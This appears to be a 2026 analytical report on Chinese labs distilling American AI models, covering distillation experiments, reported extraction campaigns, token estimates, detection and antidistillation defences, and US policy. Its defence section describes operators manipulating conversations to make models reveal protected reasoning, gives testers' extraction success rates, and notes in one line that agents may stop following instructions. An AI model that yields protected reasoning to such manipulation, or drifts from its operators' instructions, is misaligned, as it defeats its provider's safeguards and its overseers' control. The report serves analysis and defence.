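The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher therefore helps the student at first but beyond some point makes it worse, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. A follower with a small model or little training data may learn more from a mid-range teacher than from the best one.

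"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. Below that level, distillation is more efficient, but only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A follower meets this condition because its rival has already paid for the teacher. The experiments used the teacher's full output probabilities, so the exact thresholds do not apply to a follower that fine-tunes on text.

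Yang and colleagues found a case in which a weaker teacher produced better students. They collected 8,100 successful runs from each of four models, on command-line tasks that all four could solve. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest, with 69.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest, with 39.3 per cent. But a Qwen3-32B student scored 15.5 per cent after training on Claude's runs and 20.6 per cent after training on DeepSeek's.

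Claude needed an average of 3.8 turns to finish a task, and DeepSeek needed 7.3. DeepSeek was also more likely to inspect a file before changing it. When the researchers removed the inspection steps from what the student learned to write, the student's score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 per cent. Claude's shorter solutions left out much of the checking that a weaker model needs to learn.

Yang and colleagues used only tasks that every teacher could solve, which excluded the harder tasks for which a follower would most want the best model. In a separate experiment on everyday computer tasks, described below, the stronger teacher produced the better student. With the same number of runs from each teacher, a small student scored 35 per cent after copying the actions of a teacher that scored 89 per cent, and 18 per cent after copying one that scored 61 per cent. The best teacher depends on the task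 and the student, and a follower with access to several teachers can try them all.

### Learning long tasks from visible actions

A model working as an agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. A customer that runs these commands on its own computers can see them all, even if the model's reasoning is hidden. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested whether a student model could learn from the actions alone.

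They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher. It returns a summary of its reasoning but not the reasoning itself. They ran it three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, then trained the students to produce the teacher's actions after an empty reasoning section. To protect the students' other abilities, they mixed in some of each student's own earlier answers on unrelated subjects and penalised the student for changing its probabilities on those answers. In the tests, the students could again reason before acting.

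| Model | AppWorld (per cent) | SWE-bench Verified (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions only | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions and summaries | 59.1 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the teacher | 89.3 | 88.2 |

Hiding the reasoning therefore does not stop a student from learning long tasks. Removing the summaries as well makes learning harder, but a follower can partly replace them. In tests with an open-weight teacher, the researchers had a model explain each action without seeing the teacher's reasoning. These explanations gave the small student about two-thirds of the benefit of real summaries.

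The students were still far behind the teacher, especially in reliability. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and a stricter score counts a scenario only if the model completes every task in it. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 82 per cent of the scenarios, while the larger student completed 34 per cent. Chinese developers' flagship models are much larger than these students, so they might come closer to the teacher.

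### What the outputs leave out

How much a student learns from its teacher depends partly on the student's size. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion, 69.7 with 14 billion and 72.6 with 32 billion. The student's earlier training also matters, since a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 per cent, less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of abilities.

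A second constraint is coverage, which limits a follower most on rare and long tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) observes that recorded runs teach only the situations that arose while the teacher was working. A follower must think of a rare task before it can request an example. For long tasks, each example is expensive and small errors add up. A student that gets 99 per cent of steps right and cannot recover from a mistake will finish 37 per cent of tasks with 100 steps, and fewer than 1 per cent of tasks with 500.

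Having the teacher correct the student's own attempts would help with this, but the teacher is less reliable when working from them. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher that continues a student's solution becomes less accurate as the student's part gets longer.

A student learns from its own mistakes mainly through reinforcement learning, in which it has to make the attempts itself, using computing power that the follower has to pay for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Distillation can shorten this stage by giving the student a better start. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on its distilled models, although it expected that doing so could improve them substantially.

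A follower also learns little from outputs about how the leader made its model. Outputs do not show the network's design, the mix of pretraining data, the training settings or the failed experiments. Gudibande and colleagues point out that imitation does not let a follower improve directly on a closed company's design decisions, such as how it has people label data. A follower that copies a programming ability gets a model that can program, but not the method that produced the ability, which might also produce the next one. For that next ability, it must do the research itself or collect new outputs when the leader's next model appears.

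### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues described imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. The losses above that compare the two models' probabilities support this, because they are lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Perfect training would therefore produce a copy of the teacher.

In practice, a student can sometimes outperform its teacher, even when it has only one. This happened in some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, although their formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. A follower can also improve on its teacher deliberately, by combining teachers, selecting their best answers or continuing with reinforcement learning.

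Hinton and colleagues combined ten teachers in speech recognition by training ten networks of the same design and averaging their predictions. One such network classified 58.9 per cent of the short sound frames correctly, and the average of all ten classified 61.1 per cent. A single student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8 per cent, which was better than a typical teacher.

A follower could collect answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, but if it sees only text, it cannot average the probabilities they assign to each token. It would have to choose between their answers or train on all of them. Song and Zheng caution that a student model distilled from several specialist models does not automatically keep all their strengths.

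Selection works even with one teacher, because a model's best attempts are better than its average ones. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0 per cent of them. A follower that can check answers can keep only the correct ones, and so train on better work than the teacher usually produces. A follower that can't check answers can use the most common one, which raised R1's accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

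But better examples do not guarantee that the student will match them. For SWE-bench, Kopiczko and colleagues kept only the 2,970 of 4,000 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna solved the task, and their students still solved less than half as many test problems as the teacher.

Reinforcement learning gives the student a goal other than imitation. Agarwal and colleagues combine the two by maximising

(1 − α) r(y) − α D(y)

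averaged over the student's attempts y. Here r(y) is the reward for an attempt, D(y) measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's along it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the student only imitates. As α falls, the reward counts for more, and the student can depart from the teacher wherever doing so earns a higher reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training that used only rewards from automatic checks, with no examples of reasoning to copy. A follower could start with distillation and then train further this way, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer. That could take its model past the one it copied.

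Whether a student can surpass its teacher depends partly on their relative sizes. Song and Zheng describe a method that combines on-policy distillation with rewards from automatic checks. Students trained this way beat their teachers' reported scores when they were the same size as their teacher or had several teachers, but a student of a different size scored below its teacher. To surpass a leader's model, a follower would therefore probably need a base model of similar strength and enough computing power for its own reinforcement learning. Those are among the most expensive parts of building a frontier model, and the leader will have been working on a successor in the meantime.

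## How much of the followers' progress has come from distillation?

Chinese developers have collected enough output from American models to make a real difference to post-training. How much their models gained is uncertain, because outsiders cannot see what the developers did with the data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less computing power. That would make up for much, but not all, of the followers' shortage of chips.

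### What the leading companies have reported

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of coding and of using software tools, while DeepSeek's campaign focused on reasoning and grading. Anthropic identified the companies from technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

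In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind against it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts its size at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

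By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. At its peak the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to match February's total for all three companies in under six days. Anthropic said that Alibaba was collecting Claude's reasoning and had used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had also sent their own models' conversations with users to Claude, then trained on Claude's responses.

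OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation of their models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed Chinese firms for large distillation campaigns. On 8 September, three American security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

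The exchange counts come from Anthropic, whose model the followers were copying, and outsiders cannot check them. They also leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic has a stake in how people read the counts, since it supports export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep the controls.

PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy called a White House accusation in April "pure slander". Chinese regulators were more conciliatory when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

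### What Chinese documents show

Followers' own publications are better evidence that copying happens, because followers have no reason to exaggerate it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating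 several AI agents. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

These papers show that training on American outputs is routine in Chinese research. They provide little evidence about flagship models because they describe academic projects and smaller systems. The government documents in the review encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not direct companies to copy American models.

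### How much training data the exchanges could supply

If each exchange yielded 5,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would come to roughly 80 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to 0.75 billion. The 5,000-token figure is about the average length of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

Several groups have published the size of their fine-tuning datasets. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists two open datasets, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives the size of the dataset for the open model Olmo 3.

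| Data | Exchanges or examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.75 billion |
| Moonshot's, reported in February | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| MiniMax's, reported in February | 13 million | 65 billion |
| Alibaba's, May to July | 151 million | 755 billion |
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning set | about 1 million | 0.5 billion |
| DeepSeek's samples for distilling R1 | 800,000 | 4 billion |
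| OpenThoughts 3 fine-tuning set | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | – | 20 billion |

The February total is four times as large as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and twenty times as large as the set used to distill R1. But it is small next to the pretraining data for frontier models, which includes "multi-trillion-word corpora" (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Even if a follower pretrained on only two trillion tokens, 80 billion would be 4 per cent of that. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have built much of their post-training on Claude's outputs, but their models' broad knowledge must have come mostly from elsewhere.

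The result depends on the assumed length of an exchange. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. At 25,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as many as the R1 set. Interconnects still expected them to have negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and suspected that a small team had collected them for an experiment.

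The calculation also counts every token as training data. Much of an exchange may be the follower's own prompt, and developers often use a strong model to clean up data they already have, using many tokens to produce a few good ones. Interconnects adds that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so a large collection does not guarantee a large improvement. On the other hand, the February figures cover only one American company's models and only the use it had detected by then.

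### Other ways to catch up

Followers can also invent better methods or reproduce the leaders' methods. Epoch AI notes that these routes, like distillation, narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders.

Chinese laboratories have invented useful methods. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that reduces the memory a model needs when running, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. A shortage of chips gives these laboratories a strong reason to look for more efficient methods and take risks on unusual designs. But the largest advances of recent years came from Google and OpenAI, including the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. Epoch AI also points out that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. It therefore doubts that followers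 invent faster than leaders.

Followers can learn the leaders' methods from published papers, from conversations between researchers and by hiring. Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, points out that a valuable secret about training may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs often take such secrets with them. Secrets are also stolen. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. These cases show that the leaders' secrets leak, but they don't show how much any Chinese developer gained.

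Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and some used much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It is hard to say how much of this progress was reproduction and how much was distillation, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples, but it is a different model from the finished R1, so its training does not show whether R1 relied on distillation.

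Methods also flow from followers to leaders, particularly when the followers publish their work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI thinks that followers can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power by reproducing leaders' methods, because the exchange goes both ways and a follower needs months for a new training run.

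Chinese developers can reduce that shortage directly by renting chips through cloud services or buying smuggled ones. Epoch AI suspects that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not changed much, and that this has kept the gap in capability steady. If so, the steady lag is not evidence of distillation.

American developers also buy a lot of training data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay doctors, scientists and engineers to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that American laboratories are in effect distilling from people, while Chinese laboratories distil from American ones because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, found no comparable data industry in China. One team had tried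 local suppliers and found the quality poor. On this account, distillation saves followers money and time by replacing data they could otherwise buy.

A follower can also use a leader's model as a research assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its infrastructure for building models, create environments for reinforcement learning and study new network designs. This help could speed up Alibaba's progress without adding any of Claude's output to its training data, so it is not distillation and would not show up in a count of training tokens.

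### How large is distillation's share?

In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Experiments in its September report give this claim some support. Distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and long tasks, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. But Anthropic did not report the size of those gains, and a model that already has strong post-training might gain less.

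The American government goes further. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the security agencies' September advisory presents distillation as how Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual research costs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

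SCSP shares the government's concern about the campaigns but is more careful about attributing Chinese progress to them. It accepts that Chinese engineering has improved and states that benchmark results cannot separate a follower's own progress from gains due to distillation. Its figures also fit poorly with the idea that the amount of copying determines the gap. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell to about 3 points in January 2025 and then grew to about 9 by November. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported came in 2026, long after the gap was smallest.

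Differences between the Chinese companies support the same conclusion. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet has one of China's most powerful models. Moonshot makes the highest-ranked Chinese model, although Anthropic's February report attributes nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax. Sokhansanj concludes that distillation's effect on models near the frontier is unproven. Distillation might mostly help smaller models, or help large ones only marginally.

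This argument has weakened since Sokhansanj made it in July. Anthropic's September report describes further activity by DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the February counts understate what they collected. Sokhansanj also saw no evidence that distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic has since reported that some of them obtained Claude's reasoning traces. A few good traces may be worth more than millions of ordinary answers, so volume may be a poor measure of benefit.

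Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation, and that it clearly helped them. But Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they could follow so closely, since it supplies training data for part of a much longer process.

In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, says most of distillation's benefit comes in the early stages of post-training, when examples from a stronger model teach a student model to reason in a new subject. He thinks this could help a lot in theoretical physics, for example, where American models are far ahead. A follower must then generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Lambert therefore thinks distillation's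 contribution is shrinking.

He also doubts that followers need the leaders' newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and researchers who build open datasets often find that a smaller, less obvious model is the best teacher. If open-weight models are good enough teachers, followers can increasingly distill from one another's models.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, likewise argues that large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Good examples make the start of this process more efficient, but a developer can instead repeatedly train a model on the best of its own answers. In Beren's experience, the harder problems are building varied environments and stopping the model from exploiting faults in the grading, and a follower has to solve these for itself.

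A stage that contributes little to the final score may still be expensive to replace. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong base model and a system near the frontier. DeepSeek's experiments with R1's outputs support this, but the student models were much smaller than today's flagships and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

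Epoch AI's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much distillation might matter. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, distillation makes that power go k times as far, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective computing power. The share of the gap that distillation closes is then

log k / log 10

For k = 3 this is 48 per cent, and for k = 6 it is 78 per cent. The second value uses Olmo 3's saving in training tokens as an upper bound. Both percentages are probably too high because they assume the leader gets no similar saving, but the leading companies train on outputs from their own models, including some they never release.

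Even at the lower percentage, distillation would be important in keeping followers close to the leaders. But that would not mean that half of their models' abilities came from the leaders. A follower with no access to American models would still have its own base model and reinforcement learning, and whatever it could learn from published research. By this estimate, it would be further behind but far from having to start over.

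### What evidence would settle the dispute

Just Security observes that the gain from a particular campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability, the model and the laboratory's skill. One source of evidence is traces of the teacher in a student's writing. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, and researchers have compared the words that different models overuse to infer which were trained on another's outputs. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, although Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues) proposes a more systematic way to measure how heavily a developer has distilled a model. These methods can show where training data came from, but a model can pick up another's habits of speech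 without becoming much more capable.

Researchers could measure the benefit directly by training two copies of a strong open-weight base model, one with a leader's outputs and one with the best data available elsewhere, then giving both the same large amount of reinforcement learning. If the two then performed about equally well, Beren and Lambert would be right that the later stages matter most. If the copy trained with the leader's outputs stayed well ahead, Anthropic's position would look stronger. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI could study how much distillation contributes, particularly to dangerous abilities.

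A real loss of access would be the most informative event. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot more than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Alibaba's enormous use of Claude casts some doubt on whether the laboratories inside large companies would be hurt less. If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, their lag should grow after a cut-off and remain longer than before. If distillation mainly saves them money on data, the lag should grow for one generation of models and then recover as they find other suppliers. The effect would take months to appear, because models already in training would include the old data. It would also reflect the loss of a research assistant as well as the loss of training examples.

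Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of how much followers depend on distillation. Anthropic never made it generally available and has seen no attempt to distil it. Five months after Anthropic announced it, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools, as Mythos Preview could. Zhipu AI apparently achieved this without copying the first model to have that ability. Zhipu could still have learned from other strong models that went on sale in the meantime, and one of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disrupted involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. A clearer test would need an ability that every leading company kept private for longer than followers usually take to catch up.

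## Can the leaders cut followers off, by guarding their models or by keeping them private?

Leaders can make copying slower and more expensive, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sharply reduced how much hidden reasoning outsiders could extract from their models. They cannot stop copying altogether while a model is on sale, because an answer that helps a customer can also help train a follower's model. Keeping a model private prevents followers from training on its answers, but they can still learn from another lab's model, and the leader gives up revenue that would pay for its chips.

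### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is often the most valuable part of its output to a follower, so leading companies usually show customers only a summary. Xu Chao, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), reports that in a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The student trained on summaries failed about 44 per cent more tasks but was still capable at programming. OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* by the software blogger O’Shei (2026). The advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

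Summaries protect the reasoning only if outsiders cannot get the model to reveal the original. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been trying to do this since at least early July 2026. They manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

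Both companies responded by tying the reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that followed, so the customer cannot question the model about it in a new context. Anthropic does not let accounts created after 31 August edit the conversation history when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Both companies also use separate models, called classifiers, to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. Xu reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract the reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for the requests it blocks.

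The companies report large effects from their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data, a figure that refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI published its results in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its own testers extracted reasoning from earlier requests in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) ("OpenAI releases defences against adversarial distillation").

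An attacker needs about two attempts to get one trace at a success rate of 54 per cent, but about 500 at 0.2 per cent, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. A million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces if nobody stopped the attacker. OpenAI's testers also used a fixed set of attacks, while real operators will look for new ones.

Anthropic's remaining 1 to 10 per cent could also be a lot of data. One per cent of the estimated 755 billion tokens in Alibaba's exchanges with Claude is about 7.5 billion, nearly twice what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The true remainder would be smaller, since only part of each exchange is reasoning. But even a small amount of reasoning data can help a follower a lot. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a base model on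 only tens of thousands of traces made it outperform o1-preview. The reductions should hurt followers most when they need examples from many different subjects.

The new defences also do not alter ordinary answers or visible actions. Kopiczko and colleagues showed that student models can learn long tasks from a teacher model's actions alone, though less well than with summaries. A company cannot hide those actions from customers who pay for them.

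Guarding models also causes problems for honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run an AI agent need to see its reasoning, because that is often where the first sign appears that the agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, they may notice only after the agent has done damage. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing the conversation.

### Finding the copiers

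A company can also try to identify followers and refuse to serve them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides the evidence into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from and how the account behaves over time. A single request rarely proves anything because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, every common distillation method also has innocent uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks ordinary on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

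Followers hide most of this evidence by buying access through resellers. The three campaigns Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the followers' requests with those of unrelated customers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions, and that another reseller lists bans as a normal operating expense. Resellers can disguise a customer's identity and location, but the prompts must still reach the model, so whoever runs the model can read them.

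Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to DoNews. These numbers could mean that the companies catch most copiers, or that copiers easily replace banned accounts.

The evidence is also spread across several companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share it with Anthropic. If a follower divides its requests among several services, each provider sees only part of the campaign. The companies could pool their evidence, but CNAS reports that they worry about competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies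 could then tell that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has begun to share information among its members, but xAI was not a member in June.

CNAS and Anthropic disagree about how strongly companies want to stop distillation. CNAS thinks their incentive is strong, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from its requests. Anthropic says the industry often has an incentive to allow it, since distillers pay for what they use and defences are expensive. By Xu's account, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of business. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford to lose that, so CNAS is probably right about the leaders. Anthropic's argument applies better to resellers and cloud companies, which earn money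 from the traffic and have no lead to protect.

A company gains much less from defending its models alone than from doing so alongside its competitors, because followers can move to a less protected model of similar strength. Anthropic gives this as one reason for publishing its methods. Followers can also learn from one another. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability and released its model's weights, the others can distil from that model freely. Every company that sells a comparable model therefore has to stop even the most determined follower.

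### Outputs that make bad training data

Instead of hiding a trace, a company could release one that reads normally but trains a student badly. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a method for doing this. The leader does not know which student the follower will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each token a that the teacher might write next, it estimates Δ(a | hₜ), the harm that training on that token would do to the stand-in's performance on a set of test problems. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

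exp( log p(a | hₜ)/T + λ Δ(a | hₜ) )

Here p is the teacher's usual probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual. As λ rises, the teacher increasingly favours harmful tokens, though the first term still steers it away from tokens that make no sense.

Calculating the harm directly would take a separate training step for every possible token. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They work out once which small change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at the test problems fastest, and make a copy with that change. Then

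Δ(a | hₜ) ≈ [ log p₋(a | hₜ) − log p₀(a | hₜ) ] / ε

where p₀ is the stand-in's probability, p₋ is the worsened copy's and ε is the size of the change. A token is harmful if the worsened copy favours it more than the original does. The leader needs to run only two small models alongside the teacher.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They could make the traces harmful enough that training on them left the student worse than before, while the teacher still answered 70 per cent of the problems correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model write more randomly, could harm the student as much, but it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in, so the leader would not need to guess the follower's model exactly.

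The method still reduces the teacher's accuracy in exchange for protection, and it can make the trace less useful to honest readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using it sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning, even when it reached the right answer. Other researchers have tried to reduce these problems. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished, which leaves its answers unchanged, and reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that a follower is less likely to notice the changes.

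A follower could also train the damage away. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling on a 0.5-billion-parameter student and found that the defense broke easily once the student went through reinforcement learning. The student was tiny, but the finding matters because followers near the frontier already train their models extensively with reinforcement learning. Harmful traces might therefore make them use some extra computing power without preventing them from gaining the ability. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without affecting legitimate customers. The published experiments suggest that doing both will be difficult.

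### What the law adds

American law has so far mostly helped companies defend themselves. On 15 April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

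On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memo directs federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The Next Web points out that it is a policy statement with no sanctions attached, although PBS (2026) reported it as a promise to crack down on the companies responsible. Kratsios also wrote that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). IAPS, a policy institute that favours stronger action, called in *AI Distillation Attacks* for further measures that would name specific penalties and address followers' access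 to advanced chips.

In a June memo, the government told the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Lambert doubts that Fable came out early enough to influence K3 much. In October members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The Huizenga bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

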